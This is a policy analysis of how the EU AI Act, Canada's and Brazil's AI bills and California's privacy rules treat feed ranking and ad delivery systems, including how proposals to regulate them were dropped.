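A voting advice tool asks people about political issues and shows the party closest to their answers. The Commission counts such a tool as high-risk only if it meets the definition of AI, even though it is meant to affect votes. A static questionnaire with fixed scoring does not meet that definition.

Suppose a tool has ten statements, and a user agrees with party A on seven of them and party B on six. With one point per statement, party A comes first. Now suppose the developers fit weights to past users' answers and votes, which gives two statements a weight of 3 and the other eight a weight of 1. If party B agrees with the user on both of the heavier statements and party A agrees on neither, party B wins by 10 points to 7.

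The second tool derived its weights from data, so there is a good argument that it is AI and therefore high-risk. If staff had typed in the same weights, the user would get the same advice, but no duties would apply. The developers of the fitted version might also dispute its status, because a Commission footnote excludes "purely statistical matching without adaptive or inferential features". That wording makes the status of regression open to argument again, since a fitted weight can be both statistical and inferred.

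### The final guidelines and the start date

The European Commission has not yet finalized these examples. It extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. No final version had appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not bind courts, but a company that departs from them will need to give the authorities a good reason.

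The European Union postponed the Annex III rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply. By October, European Parliament Research counted one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

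The further delay for systems already in service also lets a provider keep supplying identical units of an older design. That rule suits a machine or a boxed product, but an ad delivery system runs as a single copy on the platform's servers, and engineers change it constantly. A platform could argue for years that no single change was significant, as X could about each small adjustment to its weights.

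### How far the bans reach feeds and ads

Unlike the high-risk rules, the Article 5 bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability can be broken through a system's effects, so a platform can't defend its feed by saying it only meant to show people interesting posts.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices leave most personalisation outside the bans. They do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, and the Act's preamble protects ordinary commercial practices that comply with the law. The ban on manipulation covers only techniques that undermine a person's ability to make an informed choice. Under the guidelines, a system can use such techniques without anyone intending it, for example because it learned them from training data or human feedback. This is relevant to engagement-optimised ranking, which learns from what users respond to.

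Two of the Commission's examples of exploiting vulnerability are similar to commercial feeds and ads. In one, a system targets people in poor postcodes and desperate financial circumstances with ads for predatory loans. In the other, a game analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. An ad delivery system that had learned to show high-cost loans to people in debt would resemble the first example, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, not just more clicks.

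A feed that shows a 15-year-old one sad video after another is harder to classify. Her age is a vulnerability under the Act, and the preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so the regulator would not need to identify a single damaging video. The platform would reply that it applies the same formula to adults and so does not exploit her age. The regulator could answer that the formula works on her partly because she is 15, but it would need evidence that teenagers respond differently and come to serious harm.

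The Commission can avoid much of this by using the Digital Services Act, as it did in its findings against TikTok's feed. Under that Act, it has to show that a platform assessed or reduced its risks inadequately, which is easier than proving that the ranking distorted a person's behaviour and harmed them. The maximum fine for a practice banned by the AI Act is 7% of worldwide turnover, not much above the 6% under the Digital Services Act.

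The 2026 amendments link the AI Act to the Digital Services Act. They gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, sole power to supervise providers of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities that suspect a violation must ask the office to act, and it has four months to say whether it will. The office starts with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, and officials working on that law may ask it whether one of the AI Act's bans applies. But officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which limits how far a damaging internal document from a case about platform risks could support a case about a ban.

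The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern ranking.

### Studies of real systems

In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 systems used in business functions to estimate how many the Act would regulate. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, many of which were in employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had estimated 5% to 15% for the whole market.

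*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) classified German AI products and projects from a public database under the Commission's 2021 draft. It found that about 30% would be regulated and the rest would be low-risk, and that many provisions were too vague to apply with confidence.

Neither sample represents the whole market, and both studies predate the final text, which added the Article 6(3) exemptions and changed the definition. The studies still support the view that the list matters more than the definition, because the systems appliedAI could not classify were those whose use was hard to match to a listed category. Examples like those in the 2026 draft should reduce the share of unclear cases for job ads and political ads, but they will do less for creators and recruitment sites, which have no such examples.

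### The four test systems across the laws

The table assumes a large commercial platform and uses the draft guidelines as they stood in May 2026. Its last column lists the feature of each law that most affects the results. The EU bans have their own row because they depend on effects, while the high-risk rules depend on purpose.

| Law | Neural feed ranker | Regression feed ranker | Newest-first feed | Ad delivery system | What mostly decides |
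|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No | No | No | Yes, if it handles job or political ads | List of uses |
| EU AI Act, bans | Possibly | Possibly, if regression is AI | No | Possibly | Harmful effect |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under its advertising rules | Type of service |
| Colorado, 2026 act | No | No | No | No | List of decisions |
| Texas, 2025 act | Only with intent | Only with intent | Probably not | Only with intent | Proof of intent |
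| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | No | No | No | List of uses (hiring and promotion) |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Computation and generality |
| China, 2022 rules | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Definition |
| California and New York, addictive feeds | Yes, for minors | Yes, for minors | Exempt | Unclear | Data used for ranking |

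## Attempts in the EU, Canada and Brazil to list content ranking as high-risk

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover ordinary feeds because Annex III does not list them. In 2023 and 2024, politicians in the EU, Canada and Brazil each worked on a draft law that listed feeds as high-risk. The EU's negotiators dropped the entry, Canada's bill died in committee, and Brazil's senators removed theirs days before passing the bill. Platforms had strong reasons to oppose these entries, but in each place something else could also explain the outcome.

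### The European Parliament's entry for the largest platforms

The European Parliament added feeds to the high-risk list, which had not included them in either the Commission's 2021 proposal or the Council's 2022 position. Parliament's plenary adopted the change on 14 June 2023, along with many other amendments, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*.

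Accounts differ on who was responsible for the entry. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, credits Green lawmakers with proposing it, while *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that centre-left members obtained it. Both could be right if one group proposed the entry and the other secured it in negotiations inside Parliament.

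The entry was added to Annex III's area on justice and democratic processes. It covered AI systems that social media platforms use "in their recommender systems" to recommend user-generated content, but only if the Commission had designated the platform as very large under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Nine of the seventeen platforms designated by then were shops, app stores, maps and similar services rather than social media, so the entry left out Amazon's product rankings. It also left out ad delivery, because paid ads are not ordinarily user-generated content.

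Both the neural feed ranker and the regression feed ranker would have been on the list if a large social network ran them. The newest-first feed might have been too, because Parliament's definition of AI at that stage did not require inference. The final definition does, so the same entry would have covered only the two learned rankers.

Parliament wanted to list these platforms because their large number of users lets them strongly influence online safety, elections and "the shaping of public opinion and discourse", according to a summary of the draft by Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm. Listed platforms would have had to meet the Act's requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

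Parliament had also weakened the entry by adding a second condition for every listed use. A system counted as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, judged by severity, intensity, probability, duration and the number of people affected. A platform could have told the authorities that its feed posed no such risk.

In the autumn, negotiators decided that a listed system that profiles people could not use the exemptions. Learned feed rankers profile every user. If Parliament's entry had survived alongside this rule, a large social network could not have argued that its main feed was low-risk. The entry therefore became a much bigger threat to platforms while negotiators were still deciding whether to keep it.

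### How the entry disappeared

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a confidential negotiating note of 25 September, shows each institution's version side by side, with a fourth column for the draft agreement. Spain, which then chaired the Council, coloured each row green if negotiators had provisionally agreed on it and red if they had left it for later.

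In the note, the row for Parliament's addition on systems meant to influence elections is green, and the fourth column repeats Parliament's wording in full. The adjacent row, for its addition on recommender systems, is red, with an empty fourth column. Spain said the red rows in this list were linked to other disputes, over banned practices and law enforcement. Recommender systems have no obvious link to either, and the note gives no separate reason for holding them back.

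The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on the high-risk list. In a second Council of the EU note, dated 17 October, Spain said it would return to the list on 24 October with its existing mandate from the member states. That mandate contained no text on recommender systems, so Spain had nothing to offer Parliament on them. The entry was still under negotiation some weeks later, when Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, complained about it and reported that the list awaited further discussion.

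Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the final Annex III has no entry for feeds. The European Parliament's announcement of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, highlights the bans on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Those bans can in principle apply to a feed, but only where a regulator can show significant harm. The proposed entry would have required platforms to do checks before any harm occurred.

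### What the companies asked for

The clearest request to delete the entry came in July 2023 from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google. It gave negotiators four reasons in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act*.

- Recommender systems "merely" personalise what users see and pose no significant risk in themselves.
- The DSA already makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems.
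- The Commission alone enforces those DSA duties, so a second law could set two enforcers against each other.
- A system is high-risk or it is not, whatever the size of the company that runs it.

CCIA Europe's first reason is the weakest. Gauthier and colleagues later found that X's ranked feed shifted users' political views in that same summer of 2023. CCIA Europe could not have known this, but it also offered no evidence for its claim.

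The new entry overlapped with the DSA, and Deloitte reports that Parliament's draft preamble addressed this in two ways. Complying with the AI Act was supposed to help platforms meet their risk duties under the DSA, and the authorities responsible for the DSA were supposed to enforce the new entry. This would have reduced the friction without making the entry redundant, because the DSA covers what a feed does to its users, while the AI Act's high-risk rules also cover how engineers built it, what data they used, and who can intervene. The Commission has since used the DSA against the feeds themselves, which gives the companies' argument some support. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes that the Commission is also still investigating "rabbit hole" effects on Facebook and Instagram.

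Spain applied the same argument about size elsewhere in the September note. It proposed removing an exemption for small firms that score people's credit, because the harm to an applicant does not depend on the size of the lender. That reasoning holds for a refused loan but much less for public opinion. Even if a feed with 100,000 users and a feed with 100 million treat each person identically, only the larger one is likely to swing an election. Parliament's size limit therefore suited the harm it had in mind, though it would not have protected teenagers on smaller apps.

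DOT Europe (2023), another association of internet companies, wrote to the negotiators on 23 October, the day before the fourth trilogue. It said that the DSA "adequately regulates VLOP [very large online platform] recommender systems", and in the same point asked the negotiators not to make every system that profiles people high-risk. Accepting either position would have kept feeds out of the strictest rules.

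### Meta's 134 pages

Meta also lobbied governments directly. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* describes a 134-page document, obtained through an access-to-documents request, that the company sent to member states during the trilogues. Meta copied the format of the negotiators' working paper, with three columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Where the official version has the draft agreement, Meta put "Meta's suggestion", with its reasons for rewording dozens of articles.

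The format matters because an official could have pasted a line from that fourth column straight into a negotiating text. Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta argued that the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright and objected to reporting on the environmental impact of large models, but it does not discuss the recommender entry. The documented evidence that industry opposed that entry therefore comes only from the two trade associations, to which Meta belonged.

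If lobbying decided the outcome, the associations should have done well on their other requests too. They had mixed results.

| Request | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Delete the entry on recommender systems | Deleted |
| Delete the entry on influencing elections | Kept |
| Stop profiling from making a listed system high-risk in every case | Profiling rule kept |
| Avoid several tiers of duties for general-purpose models | Two tiers adopted |
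| Drop the summary of copyrighted training data | Summary of training content required |
| Drop the ban on exporting prohibited systems | Dropped |
| Leave fraud detection out of the credit-scoring entry | Left out |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison. CCIA Europe wanted both entries deleted and argued in the same section of one paper that other EU law already covered them, but only one was deleted, so the overlap argument can't have been enough by itself. The elections entry applied to anyone who set out to influence votes, and it did not cover campaign logistics. The feeds entry applied to a few named companies regardless of intent, and their first DSA risk assessments had been due to the Commission only since August.

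Most likely, the member states had never wanted feeds on the list and had a respectable reason to refuse in the DSA. Parliament's negotiators probably gave up the entry to protect provisions they cared about more, such as limits on police use of facial recognition. The companies' papers may have strengthened the governments' resolve, but the governments did not need them for the argument, which anyone who had worked on the DSA a year earlier would have known.

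### Counting the lobby meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures are the best available measure of access. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, and 185 of them (67%) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society groups had about one meeting in ten. At the top of the Commission, 84 of 97 meetings were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with researchers.

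The counts of MEPs' meetings come from Parltrack, a project that collects the European Parliament's public data. On 12 October 2023 it gathered 51,846 registered lobby meetings, including 12,924 from 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as AI-related if its title or the related file mentioned artificial intelligence in any language. It then sorted the lobbyists into categories using public information, and left the category blank where it found none.

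This method counts a meeting about AI in hospitals, which is unrelated to feeds. It misses a meeting that an MEP registered as "Digital Services Act: recommender systems", even though that meeting could have been entirely about the disputed entry. It also misses any meeting that MEPs did not register. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release describes the counted meetings as being on "the AI Act", but a meeting with AI in its title may not have concerned the Act.

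The dates are a bigger problem with using these numbers to explain the missing entry. Of the 277 meetings with MEPs, 225 took place before Parliament's June vote, yet Parliament adopted the entry on feeds by a huge majority. The entry disappeared later, in talks with national governments, and the watchdog has no count of companies' meetings with those governments.

There is evidence that the companies were well informed about the closed talks. On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments an updated paper responding to a new plan for dividing large models into tiers, four days before the press reported the plan. Companies also commented on the high-risk list in general. Uber objected that the draft covered every AI system used in employment without a case-by-case assessment, and a wide group of firms wanted to judge for themselves whether their systems were risky.

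The companies got much of what they wanted on that last point. Negotiators adopted the exemptions now in Article 6(3), which providers apply to themselves, although Parliament's legal service had warned that an earlier version left producers too much room to decide. The documents on these exemptions show a request, repeated access, a critical legal opinion and an outcome close to the request. For feeds they show only a request and an outcome, which is consistent with influence but far from proof of it. The meeting counts show, at most, that industry had more chances than anyone else to make its case.

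Bertuzzi suggests that the Act's wording on access to self-employment could bring feeds back within its scope, though that argument is weak for the ranking system itself.

### Canada's seven classes

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote the country's privacy law. The bill put its main duties on "high-impact" systems but left the government to define that term later by regulation. Critics objected that Parliament could not know which systems it was voting to regulate.

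The first hint that the bill would cover feeds came in a government paper published in March 2023 to explain it. The paper gave online content recommendation as an example of AI that can influence behaviour, expression and emotion on a large scale, with possible effects on mental and physical health. That autumn the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee a list of seven classes of AI system, and draft amendments followed in November. Six of the classes covered employment, access to services, biometrics, health care, courts and policing, which AI laws commonly list. The remaining class covered AI used to moderate content on an online communications platform, including a search engine or social media service, or to prioritise how such content is presented.

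This entry was much wider than the European Parliament's. It covered search results and moderation as well, and it had no minimum number of users, so it would have included a small forum with a learned ranker. The revised definition of AI required a system to make inferences using a model, so it included both the neural and the regression feed rankers and probably excluded the newest-first feed. Whether the entry covered ad delivery was open to argument, since an ad is content on a platform but the entry seems to have been written for posts and search results.

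The duties would have covered only some of the concerns about feeds. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. It also addressed biased output, meaning unjustified discrimination. A company would have had to check whether its ranker might keep showing a depressed teenager videos about self-harm, but it would have had no clear duty to check for a gradual change in the political views of millions of users, because no individual is harmed in the sense the bill used.

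Platform companies opposed the class when the committee heard witnesses in early 2024, but no one removed it. That spring the committee began going through Bill C-27 clause by clause, but it stalled on the privacy provisions, which came first, and never reached the part on AI. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the end of the parliamentary session, which killed every government bill that had not passed.

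The companies got the result they wanted from a political crisis that had nothing to do with them. Lobbying could still have mattered earlier by slowing the committee down. But the committee moved slowest during an argument about privacy enforcement, and the opposition parties, which together outnumbered the government on the committee, had their own objections. Some civil society groups also wanted the government to withdraw the AI part, arguing that it had consulted too few people and left the regulator too close to the minister responsible for promoting the industry.

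Canada had spent more than two years arguing over the Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023 and which critics said would let a regulator influence what people see on YouTube. Putting content ranking and moderation on a list with policing revived this fear about free speech, although the AI bill would have required risk controls and would not have told platforms which content to promote.

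Canada had no equivalent of the DSA, so the European argument about overlap is hard to apply there. In February 2024 the government introduced a separate bill, the Online Harms Act, which would have required social media services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content. A committee member could reasonably have preferred to deal with feeds in that bill, but it died on the same day as the AI bill.

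### Brazil's entry on engagement

Brazil's Senate came closest to explicitly listing engagement-optimised ranking as high-risk. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of legal experts. The bill's first high-risk list did not include feeds. A Senate committee on AI then revised the bill, and its 2024 drafts added large-scale, largely automated content curation and recommendation by internet services, where the aim is to maximise engagement and the time people spend using them.

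Whether the entry covered a ranker depended on the ranker's purpose. A newest-first feed doesn't maximise anything, so it would have fallen outside the entry whatever the definition of AI. A platform could also have tried to avoid it by describing its aim differently, for instance as showing people content they find valuable. That would be difficult for a company like X, which publishes its weights, but easier for one that keeps them secret, so the entry would have had the awkward side effect of rewarding secrecy.

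| | European Parliament, 2023 | Canada, 2023 | Brazil, 2024 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Online platforms of any size, including search engines | Internet services operating at large scale |
| Activity covered | Recommending user-generated content | Moderating or prioritising content | Automated recommendation that aims to maximise use and engagement |
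| Neural feed ranker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression feed ranker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newest-first feed | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| Ad delivery system | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| What happened | Negotiators dropped it | The bill died | Senators removed it |

In early December 2024 the committee removed the entry as part of a deal that allowed the bill to advance, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. Unlike in Brussels, supporters of the change argued for it publicly. Opposition members, including Marcos Rogério, a senator from former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, pressed for the removal and presented it as a defence of free expression.

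Besides removing feeds from the high-risk list, the senators added a provision that only specific legislation can set rules on the circulation of online content that may affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. The bill otherwise lets regulators identify further high-risk uses, but this provision would probably stop them from adding feeds on their own.

Brazil had hardly any "specific legislation" at the time. Its 2014 internet law deals mainly with users' rights and with liability for what users post. A bill on platform duties, known as the fake news bill, failed to reach a vote in the Chamber of Deputies in May 2023, after Google put a link criticising it on its Brazilian search page, and the Chamber's leadership shelved it the following year. EU negotiators who dropped feeds from the high-risk list could point to a law in force, whereas Brazil's senators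 were pointing to a bill that the Chamber had just failed to pass. A 2025 law on protecting children online has since filled part of the gap, but only for minors.

Google's campaign shows what platforms were prepared to do in Brazil, but it concerned a different bill. The senators who removed the entry had strong reasons of their own. Bolsonaro's allies had been fighting the Supreme Court for years over orders to take down posts and accounts, and the court had blocked X throughout the country from the end of August to early October 2024. Two months later, a bill that let a regulator supervise how platforms recommend content was bound to look to them like another restriction of that kind. The platforms' interests coincided with theirs, and the public record of the vote doesn't show whose interests led to the removal. Showing that a company drafted or prompted the amendment would require correspondence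 like the papers that the Swedish government released about the EU negotiations.

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, where a special committee took it up with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (the member who writes the committee's version). Deputies can restore the entry on feeds, but the Senate, which removed it, would have the final say on that change.

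## How California's rules lost behavioural advertising

In 2025, California's privacy regulator removed behavioural advertising from its draft rules on automated decisions. Behavioural advertising means ads that software picks using a record of what a person has done online. The EU's negotiators made a similar cut when they dropped feeds from their high-risk list, but they did so in private. California's change is much easier to trace because the regulator published its drafts, the comments and its reasons.

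Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) in 2020 to enforce the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The act requires the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about, and opt out of, businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology", including profiling. It does not define the term, so the agency had to decide what it meant and which uses would trigger duties.

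The CPPA's first draft, from late 2023, was extremely broad. Its definition, as quoted on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, covered any software that used computation "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or help a person make one. The formal proposal of November 2024 was somewhat narrower. The agency revised it in May 2025, and its board adopted the revised text on 24 July without further substantive changes. The table compares the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) with the adopted text, which the agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

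| | November 2024 proposal | May 2025 revision, adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Link to human decisions | Executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making | Replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making |
| Artificial intelligence | OECD-style definition; training some AI on personal data requires a risk assessment | No references |
| Extensive profiling | Covers applicants, students and workers, public places, and behavioural advertising; requires notice, opt-out and risk assessment | Term deleted; narrower rules on applicants, students, workers and sensitive locations require only a risk assessment |
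| Behavioural advertising | Includes ads based on a company's own data | Term deleted |
| Significant decisions | Access to, or provision or denial of, eight kinds of thing, from loans to groceries | Provision or denial of five: finance, housing, education, work and health care; advertising excluded |

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

Under the 2024 proposal, a tool substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor. This would have covered Noor, the applicant with a good interview and a poor automated CV score, if the score counted for half of the decision. The employer would have had to tell her about the tool in advance and, unless an exception applied, let her opt out.

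The final definition of automated decision-making technology, in the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), covers Noor's case only if the employer decides without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the score, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. The definition therefore covers software that rejects everyone with a combined score below 65, but not a score that a manager reviews in this way before rejecting Noor.

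The change also affects older statistical scoring. In 2024 the agency proposed a general exclusion for spreadsheets, but said a company would be using automated decision-making if it ran a regression in a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common, then promoted junior staff who share those traits. The agency later deleted the example as unnecessary, but spreadsheets still lose their exclusion if they replace human decision-making. Whether a regression is covered therefore depends on how people use its output, and a firm can't avoid the rules just by moving the same calculation into a simpler program.

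The new wording hardly affected the ad delivery system and the neural feed ranker, because no employee reviews each ad or post before a user sees it. A platform could argue that its ranker has not replaced any human, since nobody ever picked posts by hand for each user. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* points out that the rules do not define "replacing". The law firm Alston & Bird reads the revised definition as leaving out technology that merely executes a decision, but the CPPA explains that it deleted "execute a decision" because "replace" already covered it. On the CPPA's reading, both systems still meet the definition, and whether any duties apply depends on the list of uses.

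### What the 2024 proposal required of advertisers

The proposal put behavioural advertising on that list as a form of extensive profiling. Its definition covered ads based on a person's activity within a company's own websites and apps, as well as across different companies' sites. A platform that chose ads for Ana and Ben based on their likes and searches would have been covered even if it never bought or passed on any data. Ads that matched the page a person was reading were exempt, as long as the company did not use the visit to build a profile.

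The platform would have had three main duties: to assess the risks before it started profiling, to give each user a notice explaining the system's logic, key parameters and intended output (such as the category of customer it put the user in), and to let users opt out. Businesses could have refused opt-outs for some hiring and security uses, but CPPA staff wrote that none of those exceptions applied to advertising. The agency had taken the same position in a fact sheet on its March 2024 draft.

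Ben would not necessarily have seen the job ad if he had opted out. If the platform, no longer allowed to profile him, replaced his predicted 1% chance of applying with 2%, the average of his and Ana's, the job ad would be worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.01 = $0.21. The shoe ad, if still worth $0.22, would win again. By the same calculation, Ana would lose the job ad she had seen if she opted out. The right to opt out protected people from profiling but did not ensure that job ads were distributed fairly.

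Ben might also have argued that the 2024 definition of a significant decision covered choosing who hears about a vacancy, because it included a decision that "results in access to" employment opportunities. The agency later weakened this argument by removing the words "access to" and replacing an open-ended description of employment decisions with a fixed list. It also ruled the argument out by specifying that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer".

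The neural feed ranker profiled users, so it counted as automated decision-making technology, but ordering posts was neither a significant decision nor behavioural advertising. Even the widest formal proposal therefore gave users no right to opt out of a ranked feed. A platform would have had advertising duties only if it reused the feed's profile of a person to choose ads. Dropping behavioural advertising eased the rules for the ad business but changed almost nothing for the feed.

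### Deleting artificial intelligence

The references to AI mattered mainly for training. The 2024 proposal required a risk assessment before a business used personal data to train automated decision-making technology or AI that was capable of certain uses, including significant decisions, deepfakes and the operation of generative models. Training an ordinary ranker that only predicts likes would probably not have required an assessment. A platform that fine-tuned a language model on its users' posts and clicks, then used it to rank the feed, would have found it much harder to argue that it was exempt.

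Training a generative model does not by itself trigger the revised training rule. According to Privacy World (2025), a law-firm blog, the rule covers only training technology that the business intends to use for significant decisions, or training for purposes such as facial recognition and identity checks. The word "intends" also helps platforms, because a model's possible uses no longer matter if the business does not plan to pursue them.

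Some commenters feared that deleting the definition of AI would let companies claim that their algorithms were AI and so exempt. The CPPA rightly rejected this concern in its replies to the second round of comments. The final definition of automated decisionmaking technology does not specify a technique, so it applies to neural networks on the same terms as regressions. Restoring the definition of AI would not have brought back any duties on advertising.

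### Whether the agency exceeded its mandate

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said the agency was making policy that belonged to the legislature and the governor. The Chamber's February comment also argued that the proposal exceeded the agency's statutory authority and conflicted with existing rights and exemptions (CalChamber, 2025). Legislators objected specifically to regulating AI, according to the law firm Freshfields. Governor Gavin Newsom also warned the agency about its mandate in a letter in late April.

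The objection was strongest on AI. The act requires the agency to write rules about automated decisions, and training a language model isn't an automated decision. A risk to privacy during training might justify a risk assessment under another part of the act, but the agency had less explicit support for that.

Each side had a good textual argument about advertising, and a court could have accepted either. The CCPA already gives people a right to stop businesses "sharing" their data, which means passing it to others for ads based on activity across different companies' sites. A business could fairly say that voters had chosen this boundary and that the agency was moving it to cover ads based on a company's own data. But the act also lists profiling among the things the rules on automated decisions should address, and picking ads from a person's predicted interests is profiling.

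The argument over "facilitate" was about what "automated decisionmaking" means. According to one comment in the CPPA's published file, which cited dictionary definitions in support, the phrase is a term of art from European privacy law, where it refers to decisions based solely on automated processing. A weakness of this comparison is that the European text contains the word "solely" and the Californian statute doesn't.

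The agency adopted much of the critics' position anyway. It said it was responding to comments asking for closer alignment with other jurisdictions, and that it wanted to concentrate on higher-risk uses and "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Colorado Privacy Act as models for its definition of a significant decision. The GDPR gives the agency less support on advertising, because a separate article lets people object to profiling for direct marketing, whoever collected the data.

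| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop regulating AI as such (legislators) | All references deleted |
| Confine the rules to solely automated decisions (filed comment) | Largely adopted, through the human-involvement test |
| Respect existing statutory limits (CalChamber) | Opt-out from ads based on a company's own data deleted |
| Put AI back (second-round comment) | Refused |
| Narrow the technology definition further (second-round comments) | Refused |

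The match is close, but the dates make influence harder to establish. The CPPA's *Explanation of Modified Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025), which staff prepared for a board meeting on 4 April, lists changes they proposed after reading the first round of comments. None concerns the definition of the technology, AI or behavioural advertising. Staff may have been leaving the largest questions to the board. By 30 April they had released a draft that mentioned neither AI nor behavioural advertising, and Alston & Bird attributes the revisions partly to what board members told staff on 4 April. Newsom's letter came after that meeting, so it can't have started the retreat, though it may have made the board less willing to reverse it.

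The politicians also had power over the agency, since the governor and legislative leaders appoint four of its board's five members and legislators could rewrite its powers. At the next meeting the chair, Jennifer Urban, raised concerns about how much staff had cut from the rules, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). The board still voted 5–0 to seek comments on the shorter version.

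Those comments came from 70 entities and ran to 575 pages, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, and the agency made no substantive changes in response. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that its narrower rules would cost businesses $4.835 billion over ten years instead of $9.725 billion. Both figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they do not isolate the cost of the advertising opt-out.

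### A human in name only

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, warned that companies could avoid the opt-out by claiming human monitoring that existed "in name only". The final wording partly addresses this. An employee who clicks "approve" does not count as involved if they don't understand the score or lack the authority to reject it.

Enforcing this is harder. A recruiter who approves 400 automated rejections in an hour has nine seconds for each applicant, far too little to analyse the score and the other relevant information. An investigator with the company's records could prove that the review was too quick, but the company first judges for itself whether it is covered, as with New York City's hiring law.

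The group's warning concerns decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. The rules exclude advertising, so a platform can keep its ads outside them without even a nominal human reviewer.

### The advertising duties that remain

Businesses that sell personal data, or share it for cross-site advertising, must still let people opt out and must now assess the risks. Suppose a shop's website tells a social media platform that Ben looked at running shoes, and the platform uses this to show him shoe ads. The shop has shared his data, so it must offer an opt-out and respect a signal from his browser refusing such sharing. If the platform instead uses Ben's likes on its own service to work out that he runs, it shares nothing and has neither duty. The rules therefore place a heavier burden on a small shop that depends on other companies' data than on a large platform that has plenty of its own.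 Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted when the revision appeared that the deleted opt-out would have covered ads based on such first-party data.

In an example from the 2024 proposal, a budgeting app wants to show its users ads for payday loans on other websites, based on evaluations of their interests and reliability. The agency gave two reasons why the app would need a risk assessment, the profiling and the sharing of data, but only the sharing still requires one. If the app showed the same ads on its own screens, using only what users had typed in, the advertising itself would no longer trigger an assessment.

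Some protections depend on the kind of data or the person's age. A business that uses sensitive data, such as health information or precise location, must assess the risks, and people can limit some uses of it. A business must also assess the risks of drawing inferences about people from their presence in a sensitive location. The agency's examples of places where people may not expect tracking include health-care facilities and food pantries, so a lender that targeted food pantry visitors with loan ads would probably need an assessment even if it used only its own data. A business that knows a user is under 16 needs consent before selling or sharing that user's data. A parent must consent for a child under 13, and older children can consent themselves.

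The agency also classes all personal information about users known to be under 16 as sensitive. A platform that ranks posts for a user it knows is 15 must therefore assess the privacy risks, whether or not it shows ads or uses AI. Even a newest-first feed is covered, because it processes the list of accounts the user follows. The agency's rules require only this assessment, but California's separate law on addictive feeds gives a right to refuse personalisation.

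| System | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ad delivery using the platform's own data | Notice, opt-out, risk assessment | None of these for ordinary adult data |
| Ads using data that another business shares | Notice, opt-outs, risk assessments | Opt-out from sharing and risk assessment, for the business that shares the data |
| Neural or regression feed ranker, adults | No advertising or opt-out duties | No advertising or opt-out duties |
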